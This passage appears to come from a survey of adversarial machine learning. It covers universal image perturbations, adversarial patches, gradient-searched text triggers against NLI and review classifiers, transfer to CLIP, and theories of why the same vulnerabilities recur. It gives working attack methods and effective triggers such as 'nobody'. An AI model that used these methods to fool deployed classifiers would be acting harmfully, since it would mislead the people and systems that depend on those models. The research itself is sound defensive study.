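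"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" explains these perturbations by the geometry of the decision boundary. A linear classifier has a single worst direction because its boundary is flat. The boundary of a deep network curves, so its direction near one image could be unrelated to its direction near another. If the directions were unrelated, a universal perturbation would have to be about as large as the random noise needed to change a label, with an L2 norm of around 20,000. The actual perturbations had a norm of 2,000, which suggests that the directions are related across images.

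To test for shared directions, the researchers computed the smallest successful perturbation for each of many images, which is perpendicular to the decision boundary near that image. They scaled these vectors to equal length, collected them in a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how strongly the vectors share directions. The values fell much faster than those for random vectors, which means that most of the perturbations lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images. The researchers then drew a random vector with norm 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the 100 strongest directions. Adding it to images not used in the calculation changed the classifier's labels for 38% of them, almost four times the rate for random noise not restricted to the subspace.

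This explains why a universal perturbation can exist, but it does not identify a single flaw to repair. Running the algorithm on the same images in a different order produced a perturbation nearly perpendicular to the first. The researchers also trained the VGG-F network further on a mixture of clean and perturbed images, then computed a new perturbation for it. The fooling rate fell only from 93.7% to 76.2%, and it was 80.0% after a second round.

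### Adversarial patches

A universal perturbation of this kind alters every pixel slightly, which is impractical outside a computer. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, instead replaced a small part of the image completely and put no limit on how visible the replacement could be:

maximise over p:  E_(x, l, t)[ log P(y* | A(p, x, l, t)) ].

The operator A applies a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of scale, to the patch p and pastes the result into image x at location l. The average covers images, locations and transformations together, so the method combines expectation over transformation with a universal attack.

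In a physical test, the VGG16 network classified a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook as "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers put a printed patch on the table, the output was "toaster" with 99% confidence.

The patch adds an object to the scene, which makes the result harder to interpret than the stop-sign trials. If a classifier must give one label to a picture of a banana and a toaster, "toaster" is not clearly wrong. Brown and colleagues therefore pasted a photograph of a real toaster into the test images as a control, and the photograph was much less effective than the patch. The networks evidently responded to something in the patch that is weaker or absent in ordinary toasters.

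Their explanation is that ImageNet photographs often show several objects but have only one correct label, so a network must learn to pick out the most salient item. The patch would then work by being more salient to the network than any real object. They therefore predicted that an object detector would label the patch a toaster and still find the other objects correctly. Later researchers built patches from features that people can recognise, which makes it easier to see what a network associates with a class.

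Patches also worked on a network the researchers had left out of the optimisation. But a patch meant for any image and an unknown network had to be much larger than an attack on one image with full access to the network. Against a commercial phone app, the printed patch had some effect only when it filled a large part of the picture.

### Text triggers and the word "nobody"

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to learn about models from universal perturbations. They searched for triggers, short sequences of words or characters that change a text model's output when placed before or after any input.

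Their clearest results are for natural language inference, where a classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). In an example from *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (Verma and Agarwal, 2024), the premise describes a woman buying food from a street vendor. The hypothesis is that a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside, so the correct class is entailment. An attacker adds one word to the start of the hypothesis and leaves the premise unchanged.

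An attacker cannot change a word by a small amount, as with a pixel value. But the network converts each word into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and the gradient shows how the loss would change if that vector moved. The search starts with the word "the" as the trigger and puts it before every hypothesis in a batch. It then looks for the replacement that minimises

(e′ − e)ᵀ g.

Here e is the embedding of the current trigger word, e′ is the embedding of a possible replacement, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to e, averaged over the batch. The product estimates how much the loss for the target class would change if e′ replaced e. Computing it takes one dot product per vocabulary word. Because the estimate is linear, it can be inaccurate when e′ is far from e, so the researchers compute the actual loss for the 40 most promising candidates and keep the best. They repeat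 this with new batches until the trigger stops changing.

Wallace and colleagues searched for trigger words using the gradients of two networks, ESIM and DA, both trained on a standard dataset called SNLI. They did not use a third network, DA-ELMo, in the search. DA-ELMo is a version of DA that takes its word vectors from a language model. The table gives each network's accuracy without a trigger, followed by its mean accuracy with the five best trigger words for that class.

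| Correct class | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.5% → 0.8% | 89.5% → 0.5% | 90.9% → 0.6% |
| Neutral | 84.6% → 3.8% | 79.7% → 16.1% | 83.0% → 19.0% |
| Contradiction | 86.3% → 78.3% | 84.8% → 66.6% | 85.2% → 65.8% |

The researchers summarise the result for entailment as a fall in accuracy from 89.94%, the mean for the three networks, to 0.55%. The trigger also determines which error occurs. DA classified 99.43% of entailment examples as contradictions when "nobody" was placed in front of the hypothesis, and 98.40% as neutral when the trigger was "championship".

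An explanation lies in the training data. For every word in the hypotheses, Wallace and colleagues computed its pointwise mutual information with each class:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / ( p(word) · p(class) ) ].

This is zero if the word is equally common in all classes and positive if it is unusually common in the given class. "Nobody" had the highest value of any word for contradiction. People who write a false statement about a scene often use a negation, and a network can use this habit without comparing the two sentences. *MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier studies found a classifier shown only the hypothesis can reach 67% accuracy on SNLI, where guessing would give about a third.

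If such associations cause the errors, words picked from the data alone should also work as triggers. Wallace and colleagues tried three words with very high PMI for contradiction. DA's accuracy on entailment examples fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". This is stronger evidence than the triggers' success, because the association correctly predicted the effect of words that the gradient search had not selected.

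Singla and colleagues found triggers without using any real data. They generated artificial inputs by changing words until the model assigned a class high confidence, then used these inputs to search for triggers. They again found "nobody", which reduced ESIM's accuracy on entailment examples from 91% to 0.06%. The trained network must therefore contain enough information about the association for an attacker to recover it.

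The contradiction examples are harder to explain. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the networks treat words shared by the premise and the hypothesis as a sign of entailment. A fixed trigger cannot increase this overlap for every pair, so it cannot push examples towards entailment. But this does not explain why triggers also rarely change contradictions to neutral. With "joyously", the most effective trigger against DA-ELMo, DA classified only 29% of contradiction examples as neutral, and that figure includes examples it already misclassified without the trigger.

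Verma and Agarwal propose that many contradiction examples already contain words that give the answer away, and that these words outweigh the trigger. They counted 312 occurrences of the five words most closely tied to contradiction, compared with 128 for neutral and 57 for entailment. The counts are consistent with this explanation, but SNLI has about 570,000 sentence pairs, so five words this rare could protect very few examples. A direct test would compare contradiction examples that contain giveaway words with those that don't.

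### When a trigger is fair evidence for the class

An adversarial example must not change a person's judgement of the input, but added words can easily do so. If "terrible" is added to the start of a film review, a classifier may be right to rate the review more negatively. Wallace and colleagues therefore excluded sentiment words when they attacked a film review classifier. Their search returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which few readers would take as criticism but which reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

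*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) allowed sentiment words and compared the gradient search with simpler ways of choosing three words. The table gives the accuracy on positive reviews.

| Words placed before the review | How the researchers chose them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.0% |
| not its forefront | Words nearest to a small gradient step | 68.0% |
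| bad, much, characters | Frequent words in negative reviews | 38.1% |
| bad bad bad | By hand | 37.8% |
| pointless sooooo lifeless | Best of a random sample of words | 11.3% |
| sucks lifeless lifeless | Gradient search | 8.6% |

"Bad bad bad" alone lowered accuracy by 53 points, about two thirds of the 82-point drop from the optimised trigger. Much of the effect thus comes from words that are fair evidence of a negative opinion. Letting three such words outweigh a whole paragraph of praise may also be a flaw, but it is a flaw in how the classifier weighs relevant evidence, which is different from responding to "zoning". The accuracy figures don't distinguish the two flaws, because they count every changed answer as an error, regardless of how a reader would judge the altered review.

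The same controls gave different results for natural language inference. A random sample of words yielded "sisters", which reduced accuracy on entailment examples from 91.0% to 0.6%. The gradient search found "mars", which reduced it to 0.1%. Even "spaghetti", which the researchers picked by hand, reduced it to 19.6%. None of these words gives a reader much reason to doubt that the woman bought something from the vendor. "Nobody" is a less clear case because it is a negation, although it does not negate anything when placed before a complete sentence.

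Retraining can help, but how much depends on the test. Verma and Agarwal trained a network for one more round on 6,000 examples, half of them with triggers. Its accuracy on entailment examples with triggers rose from 25.8% to 90.1%, but they measured this with triggers from the original attack. Arockiaraj and colleagues spent 100 rounds alternately attacking and retraining their review classifier. Its accuracy on negative reviews with triggers rose from 3.0% to only 48.8%.

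### Transfer to other models

Universal perturbations often work on models other than the one they were made for. The next table compares the fooling rate on the attacked network with the range of rates on the other five image networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested.

| Network attacked | Fooling rate on that network | Range on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
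| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

Every perturbation was less effective on other networks, but no success rate fell below 39%. Transfer was strongest between closely related networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. The perturbations with the highest success rates on their own network were not the ones that transferred best, so success against one model is a poor predictor of how widely models share a weakness.

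Triggers can transfer to quite different text models. Verma and Agarwal made triggers with ESIM and tested them on ELECTRA, a newer network pretrained on general text and then trained on SNLI. ELECTRA's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 25.8% on entailment examples and from 91.1% to 83.6% on contradictions. Random words reduced its accuracy on entailment examples to 71.2%, so part of the drop comes from adding any stray word before the sentence. The triggers also reduced ELECTRA's accuracy less than that of the 2019 networks, which had fallen below 1%.

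Transfer is less consistent in other tasks. Wallace and colleagues also attacked reading-comprehension models, which answer a question by selecting a passage from a paragraph. Their trigger for "where" questions contained the phrase "new york" among other words. The attacked model gave "new york" as the answer to 46.7% of these questions, but a model with ELMo word vectors did so for only 5.9%. When the researchers optimised the trigger on two models and then removed some of its words, the ELMo model's rate rose to 51.3%. The low initial figure therefore partly reflected overfitting to the attacked model and understated how much the ELMo model shared the weakness.

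Simple word associations did not fully explain these triggers. But when the researchers shortened each question to its question word, such as "where", the attacked model selected the planted answer every time for "who", "when" and "where" questions. The model apparently selects a phrase of the right type, such as a place, and makes too little use of the rest of the question.

Recent work extends universal perturbations to CLIP, a type of model that converts images and captions into vectors and places matching pairs close together. CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing each image with a short description of each class. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) looked for a perturbation that moves an image's vector as far as possible from its original position. They used 64 image encoders, the parts of CLIP models that process images, but took gradients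 from only 16 at each step, favouring those that the perturbation had affected least so far.

They then applied one perturbation, limited to 12/255, to nine encoders outside this pool. The encoders lost an average of 75.6% of their original accuracy across eight datasets, with losses of 63.4% on ImageNet and 89.4% on German road signs. A perturbation optimised on a single encoder caused an average loss of 48.4%. Much of the transfer therefore came from optimising on many models.

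The same perturbation had a weaker and less consistent effect on four large vision-language models, which answer questions about images or describe them. Their scores fell by 4% to 67%, depending on the model and dataset. These models use CLIP-type encoders but add a language model and further training.

Many of the perturbations also looked like buildings mixed with fragments of writing, although CLIP encoders associated them with unrelated concepts such as cheese. Encoders trained on satellite and aerial images produced patterns that resembled such images. Huang and colleagues conclude that the patterns are closely related to the encoders' training data. This is weaker evidence than the word counts for SNLI because it rests on visual resemblance, but it also suggests that universal perturbations can carry traces of training data. Transfer itself shows only that different models share a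 weakness, and researchers have proposed several explanations for this.

### Counterfactual explanations and single decisions

Wallace and colleagues argue that triggers offer insight into "global model behavior", meaning general patterns in how a model maps inputs to outputs, because triggers do not depend on the input. Singla and colleagues repeat the claim. Explainability researchers, however, often treat adversarial examples as explanations of single decisions. *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (Galinkin, 2022) lists them with counterfactual explanations among the methods for explaining models. *Explainable Information Retrieval* (Anand, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) says that an adversarial example shows the minimal changes needed to alter one prediction and explains by contrast with the original input.

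The two methods do have a common mathematical core. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, writes it as

minimise over x′:  d(x, x′) + λ · d′( f(x′), y* ).

The first term keeps the new input x′ close to the original, and the second pushes the model's output towards the desired class y*. For the rejected loan applicant, the result might be a higher salary, or it might be a false claim to own two more pets, which looks more like an attack.

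Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, regard counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples as formally equivalent. In their view, the two differ in whether the change means something to the person who receives the explanation, as a change in salary does and a change in thousands of pixel values does not. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which common methods for generating the two are equivalent. They also derive upper bounds on how far apart the methods' solutions can be, and check these bounds on real datasets.

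Freiesleben objects that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual need not be. A classifier that is always right would have no adversarial examples, but one could still ask what would turn a particular handwritten 3 into a 9. The answer would be a picture of a genuine 9, which is a counterfactual. The objection shows that the concepts differ, although on a real image classifier a single search may well produce an image that is both.

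Freiesleben's other distinction, about the size of the change, matters more for universal perturbations. A counterfactual should be the closest input with a different output, because a larger change may include parts that made no difference. Suppose a woman is rejected, and the explanation describes a man with a higher salary who would have been accepted. If the higher salary alone would have changed the decision, the explanation wrongly suggests that her gender mattered. An attacker doesn't need to explain the decision, so can accept a larger change than necessary.

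Universal perturbations fail this requirement of closeness. The figures that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give for ImageNet imply that their universal perturbation was roughly forty times as large as the smallest successful change for a typical image. It therefore does little to explain why the network classified any particular photograph as it did. The comparison with counterfactuals suits a perturbation made for one input. Anand and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey, where they describe universal triggers separately and say these can explain a model's global behaviour.

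### Wide reach and a description of the whole model

A perturbation can work across many viewpoints, inputs or models, but success across one of these does not guarantee success across the others. The 3D-printed turtle fooled a classifier from almost every angle, but its pattern was made for that one object. The trigger for "where" questions worked on many paragraphs but, in its original form, hardly affected the ELMo model. The toaster patch was designed to work across images, viewing conditions and networks, but it was less effective on networks that were not used to optimise it.

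None of these kinds of reach is a global explanation. A universal perturbation shows that f(x + δ) is wrong for most x in some collection, which is a fact about altered inputs. Someone who knows only that "nobody" leads DA to answer "contradiction" cannot predict its answer for an ordinary pair of sentences without that word, or the effect of other words. A deep network can also have many universal perturbations in nearly perpendicular directions, and finding one does not reveal the others.

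Triggers can still reasonably be called global. Freiesleben counts partial dependence plots among the global methods. These plots show how a model's average output changes with one feature, such as income. A trigger experiment similarly measures the average effect of one change over a dataset. But a partial dependence plot covers the full range of a feature the analyst chose, whereas an attack searches for the most damaging change and yields only that one. On ELECTRA, random words lowered accuracy on entailment examples by 19 points, while the optimised triggers lowered it by 64. A reader who saw only the trigger result would greatly overestimate the effect of a typical word.

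The analysis that followed the attack produced the more general findings. The trigger "nobody" drew attention to the hypotheses in SNLI, but the PMI ranking covers every word in them and gave correct predictions about words outside the search. It supports the claim that, across much of its behaviour, the model uses associations between single words and classes as evidence. This account has gaps, since "adoptive" was among the triggers that pushed examples towards neutral, but its PMI for that class was only at the 27th percentile.

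For images, the broadest result is that a small set of directions crosses the decision boundary near many different photographs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found these directions by computing a separate minimal perturbation for each photograph and looking for what the perturbations had in common, rather than by using a universal perturbation. Each minimal perturbation is the kind of probe that explains a single decision.

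## Theories of why the same failures recur

Two networks with different designs, trained separately, often make the same mistake on the same altered image. Researchers traced the mistakes triggered by the word "nobody" to the way people wrote the SNLI sentences. Image perturbations mostly look like noise, so the cause of the mistakes they produce is harder to find. The linear argument explains how many tiny changes can add up to a large effect, but not what the network has learned that makes it so sensitive to them. Researchers have looked for the reason in the training data, the way a network stores features, and the shape of the region of inputs it assigns to each class.

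### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace many adversarial errors to patterns that really do predict the class. Take two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, shifted so that its average is zero. It can be useful, robustly useful, or neither:

useful:  E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

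robustly useful:  E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0,  with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

A non-robust feature predicts the class on normal images, but an attacker can destroy or reverse its correlation with the class by making a small perturbation. Ordinary training treats robust and non-robust features alike, because any feature that predicts the class helps to lower the loss.

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a simple case in which the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution. If the features are independent, the best classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose one feature averages +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while another averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Either feature alone would classify about 98% of inputs correctly. The weights are 4 for the large feature and 40 for the small one, so a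 typical input from the first class scores 4 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 8. An attacker who can change each value by 0.2 can lower this score from 8 to −0.8, which reverses the classification. If the classifier used only the large feature, the same attack would lower its score from 4 to 3.2, and the classification would stay correct. Using the small feature is still statistically sound, because it predicts the class as well as the large one does.

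To test whether real perturbations contain such features, the researchers trained a standard network, perturbed every training image until the network misclassified it, and relabelled the image with the wrong class. A picture of a dog, changed too slightly to notice, might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

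| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards one fixed wrong class per original class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Almost every label in the perturbed training sets looks wrong to a person, yet the new network learned patterns from them that also hold for unaltered images, and those patterns must have been in the perturbations.

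In the version with random classes, a perturbation towards "cat" may also slightly strengthen features that people use to recognise cats. A network could learn from these features, because the visible content of the images is otherwise unrelated to the labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the version with fixed classes rules this out. If every dog is labelled "cat", the visible features of dogs predict "cat" during training, and a network that relied on them would call test dogs cats. The 43.7% from this version, though lower, is therefore the stronger evidence.

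Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. They began with a network that had undergone adversarial training, which uses perturbed images to teach a network to resist them. For each original image, they altered an unrelated image until this network's last internal layer responded to both in nearly the same way. The altered image should then contain the features that the robust network uses and few others. A new network trained normally on these altered images had good accuracy and resisted many attacks. When the researchers used a standard network to build the images instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance.

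If this theory is right, a successful probe has found a pattern in the dataset that other networks trained on similar data will probably use too. Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation of transfer on five network designs. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the relabelled images. They conclude that as long as a model relies on such patterns, an explanation cannot be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people.

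### Adversarial examples that contain no such features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that a different search finds a different kind of perturbation. It uses the target network f and ten other networks f_i trained on the same task, and looks for a change that fools f but none of the others:

minimise over δ:  L(f, x + δ, y*) + E_i[ L(f_i, x + δ, y) ].

The first term pushes the target network towards the wrong class y*, and the second keeps the other networks on the correct class y. The second term therefore discourages changes that work by adding a feature all the networks use.

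The resulting images fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for a standard attack. On a newly trained network not used in the search, they produced the attacker's chosen class 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, assigning each class the label of the next one in the list. A network trained on the new images classified 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly and put 75.9% of them in the next class in the list, so it had learned the visible content with the wrong labels.

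Nakkiran's figures suggest that even the standard attack produces perturbations that consist only partly of predictive features. With an L∞ limit, the network trained on relabelled images gave the correct class for 23.7% of test images and the shifted class for 40.4%, so it relied more on visible content than on the perturbations. With an L2 limit, the network relied more on the perturbations, with figures of 33.2% and 27.3%. The proportion of predictive features in a perturbation thus depends on the attack.

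A classifier can also be vulnerable when the data contain no fragile pattern. Nakkiran trained a network to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and wrong labels on 10% of the examples. Pixel values ran from −1 for black to 1 for white, and a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. The trained network fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, and a change of 0.01 per pixel reversed its answer on almost every test image. It had still been robust after one pass through the training data, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

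Engstrom and colleagues accept these results. They had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples, not all, come from useful features, and that fixing other faults in a network will therefore not remove the problem. They add that their account of transfer predicts perturbations that do not transfer and from which a new network learns nothing.

Nakkiran's objection to the definition is harder to answer. For any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust feature that agrees with it on every real image and differs only on altered ones. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features under the formal definition, so we learn nothing about a particular dataset by saying that it has them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition admits some such artificial combinations. They answer that a network trained on the relabelled images could not have classified normal images if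 the perturbations had contained only these combinations. That experiment supports the theory much more than the definition does.

### Real patterns, shortcuts and artefacts

A pattern can predict the class without being a property of the objects in the picture. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) objects that the debate has treated every pattern as either signal or noise, when signal processing has a third category, the artefact. A lens flare in a photograph is good evidence of where the light source was, but it comes from the camera as well as the scene. In the Gibbs phenomenon, a mathematical example, a finite sum of smooth waves approximating a sudden jump always overshoots next to the jump. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there. Buckner suggests that deep networks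 may also produce useful artefacts, through the interaction between the data and the network's processing.

Buckner leaves open whether non-robust features are artefacts or real properties that people cannot perceive. Many birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor, and plumage that looks dull to a person may look striking to them. Good predictions alone are not enough to tell which they are, and Buckner connects this problem with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and "grue", which means green before some future date or blue after it. The observations fit both descriptions equally well, so something else must justify expecting the next emerald to be green.

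Buckner proposes three ways to make progress:

- classify the patterns and find out which design choices produce each kind, as engineers did when they traced checkerboard patterns in generated images to one setting of the network;
- look for the same pattern with many different methods, on the assumption that an artefact of one method will not appear in the others;
- check whether changing the pattern in the world changes anything else, since a real property should have effects and a lens flare has none on the scene.

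In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) in effect ran the second of these tests. They used the method of Ilyas and colleagues to build one set of images from the features of a robust network and another from those of a standard network. They then trained networks on each set in four ways, one with labels and three without. In contrastive learning, the network learns to match two altered versions of the same image; in masked image modelling, it fills in hidden parts; and in diffusion, it removes noise. To measure what each network had learned, they added a linear classifier and divided its accuracy by the accuracy after the same training on the original images.

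On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. The corresponding scores in the original study, which used only training with labels, were 0.854 and 0.823. Adversarial examples likewise transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained in different ways. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

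Whether this makes the patterns unreal depends on what "unreal" means. Training a network to fill in hidden parts of an image mainly rewards learning large visible structures, so a faint pattern may fail this test even if it is a genuine property of the photographs. A shortcut also helps explain why a particular classifier fails, because that classifier uses it. Still, the result shows that the pattern a probe reveals depends on the training method as well as the data, so a network trained another way may not respond to it.

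The study also weakens the evidence from the robust images. Li and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, to retest networks trained on such images. With an L∞ limit of 4/255, one of these networks kept 12.37% accuracy, and a network trained by contrastive learning kept 0.23%. Changing the data alone was not enough to make these networks robust, which points to causes inside the network as well.

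### Superposition

A network's internal layers turn each input into a list of numbers, called activations. According to a common hypothesis, the network represents each feature as a direction in the space of these activations. A space with m dimensions has only m directions at right angles to one another, so a network that represents more than m features must use overlapping directions, which is called superposition. This works because most features are absent from most inputs, so features with overlapping directions rarely appear together.

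Suppose a network with two internal values must work out which of four classes has the most evidence. It can give the classes the directions right, up, left and down. Because right and left are opposites, the score for "right" is the evidence for right minus the evidence for left. Likewise, the score for "up" is the evidence for up minus the evidence for down. If an input has an evidence value of 1 for right and 0 for the others, an attacker who can change each value by at most 0.35, without going below zero, can lower right to 0.65 and raise both up and left to 0.35. The score for "right" is then 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, and the score for "up" is 0.35. The network outputs "up", although right still has almost twice as much evidence as any other class.

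With four internal dimensions, the scores would have been 0.65 and 0.35, and the network would have been correct. The attack succeeded because the attacker could use "left", which was neither the correct class nor the target. In general, if a_i is the strength of feature i and v_i is its direction, with length one, the network's reading of feature j is

a_j + Σ_(i≠j) a_i (v_i · v_j).

The sum is the interference from other features. Each term may be small, but an attacker can make them add up, as in the linear example.

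Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied small linear networks on a task of this type. Because the correct class is simply the one with the most evidence, they could calculate it exactly after every attack and did not have to assume that a small change had preserved it. They derived the most damaging direction from the networks' weights:

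δ ∝ W_eᵀ (w_k − w_j),

where W_e is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_j and w_k are the directions from which the network reads the correct and wrong classes. They compared this prediction with the perturbations that projected gradient descent found. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30.

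This agreement does not by itself show that superposition causes the adversarial examples, since a formula of this kind gives the worst direction for any linear network. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Arora, 2026) gives a similar caution about attack formulas. A control experiment by Stevinson and colleagues is stronger evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts at each tested perturbation size produced no adversarial example. Any change large enough to alter the output also altered the correct answer.

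Experiments on the same networks suggest one reason attacks transfer. When the inputs were statistically independent, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the researchers made certain classes tend to appear together, the networks arranged their features in ways that reduced interference between those classes. With the strongest such pattern, the arrangements were nearly identical apart from rotation, and 98% of attacks transferred. Networks trained on similar data may therefore share weaknesses because the data lead them to pack features similarly, even if no single feature is fragile.

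The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. The researchers trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer before the output. For each successful attack, they compared the change in each class's score with the change predicted from the angles between class directions, excluding the correct and target classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. But the two-dimensional network classified only 58.7% of normal images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one, so interference explained attacks best in the much less accurate network. Attacks on the ten-dimensional network still succeeded, although interference in its last layer contributed little. Interference in earlier layers, which this method does not measure, might have contributed.

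Stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, can also produce the effect in networks without a narrow layer. It reduced the number of dimensions that these networks effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and propose that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Their small networks compress 100 features into 20 values and then reconstruct them. Making each feature rarer led the networks to store more features, and vulnerability rose with the number stored per dimension. Vulnerability dipped once, when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs like the left and right of the example above, so the arrangement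 matters as well as the number. Conversely, adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per dimension.

Nobody yet has a method for adjusting superposition directly in a realistic network, so Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure. They trained sparse autoencoders, which approximately rebuild a network's activations from a small number of active features, on versions of the image classifier ResNet18. The autoencoders had lower error on more robust classifiers. Less superposition would explain this, but adversarial training changes a network in many other ways that could also make its activations easier to rebuild. Arora also points out that autoencoder error is a different measure from the count of features per dimension in the small networks.

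Gorton and Lewis also counted active features in the last stage of ResNet18. Clean images activated 126 features on average. Images from the iterative attack activated 351, as one would expect if the attack worked by activating many unrelated features, but images from the one-step attack activated only 128.

If superposition is the cause, an adversarial example shows which features share directions inside the network. A perturbation that turns "dog" into "cat" may contain nothing typical of cats. Gorton and Lewis believe their theory also explains the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, because the perturbations would contain interfering combinations of features that the network uses. That experiment therefore cannot be used to choose between the two theories.

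These theories may be compatible. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of small network, with 30 strong features meant to be robust and 70 weak ones meant to be non-robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four tested levels of rarity. At two of those levels, a network trained in the ordinary way dropped none. This suggests that adversarial training removes non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so reduces superposition.

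However, the design made this outcome likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so they counted about 900 times as much in a loss based on squared error. The attacker could change the input by up to a tenth of its typical size, or around 1 or more, while no weak feature could exceed 0.2, so an attack could swamp any weak feature. The networks also only reconstructed their inputs, so "non-robust" meant faint and had nothing to do with predicting a class. Elimadi acknowledges that the setting only approximates the original idea and names larger networks as the next step.

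### The shape of the regions assigned to each class

Salvatore and colleagues propose that adversarial examples exist because a network confidently assigns far more images to a class than a person would. They define the class's perceptual manifold as the set of all images to which the network gives a probability above 0.9 for that class.

To sample it, they start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes 0.9. They then estimate how many dimensions a collection of such samples spans, using the participation ratio:

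d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²).

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, d is 3. If almost all the variation is in one direction, d is close to 1.

The images that a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigned to a class spanned about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while the real photographs in a class spanned about 10. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. The gap also appears in larger networks. For a standard ImageNet classifier, the estimate was more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, against about 20 for photographs. CLIP gave similarly high figures, and they were no lower for a meaningless string of letters than for "a photo of a bedroom".

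A simplified calculation relates dimension to distance. If the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D, its expected squared distance from a random point is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the typical radius. The first term shrinks as the set gains dimensions, because there are fewer directions in which the point can lie outside it. In simulations with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a set with few dimensions to about 50 for one that used them all. Even 50 is large compared with real attacks, however. Changing every value by the usual 8/255 gives a squared distance of only 3, so the calculation supports the direction of the effect but does not explain perturbations that small.

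Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. As they predicted, networks with higher robust accuracy had sets with fewer dimensions that were farther from random starting images. The sets for the most robust networks still averaged about 250 dimensions.

| Robust accuracy | Estimated dimensions | Sampled images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 3,060 on average | Noise |
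| 43.2% | From 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Unrecognisable |
| 60.0% | 289 (horse) and 307 (dog) | Recognisable for these two classes |
| 71.1% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog) and 140 (horse) | Recognisable for these three classes |

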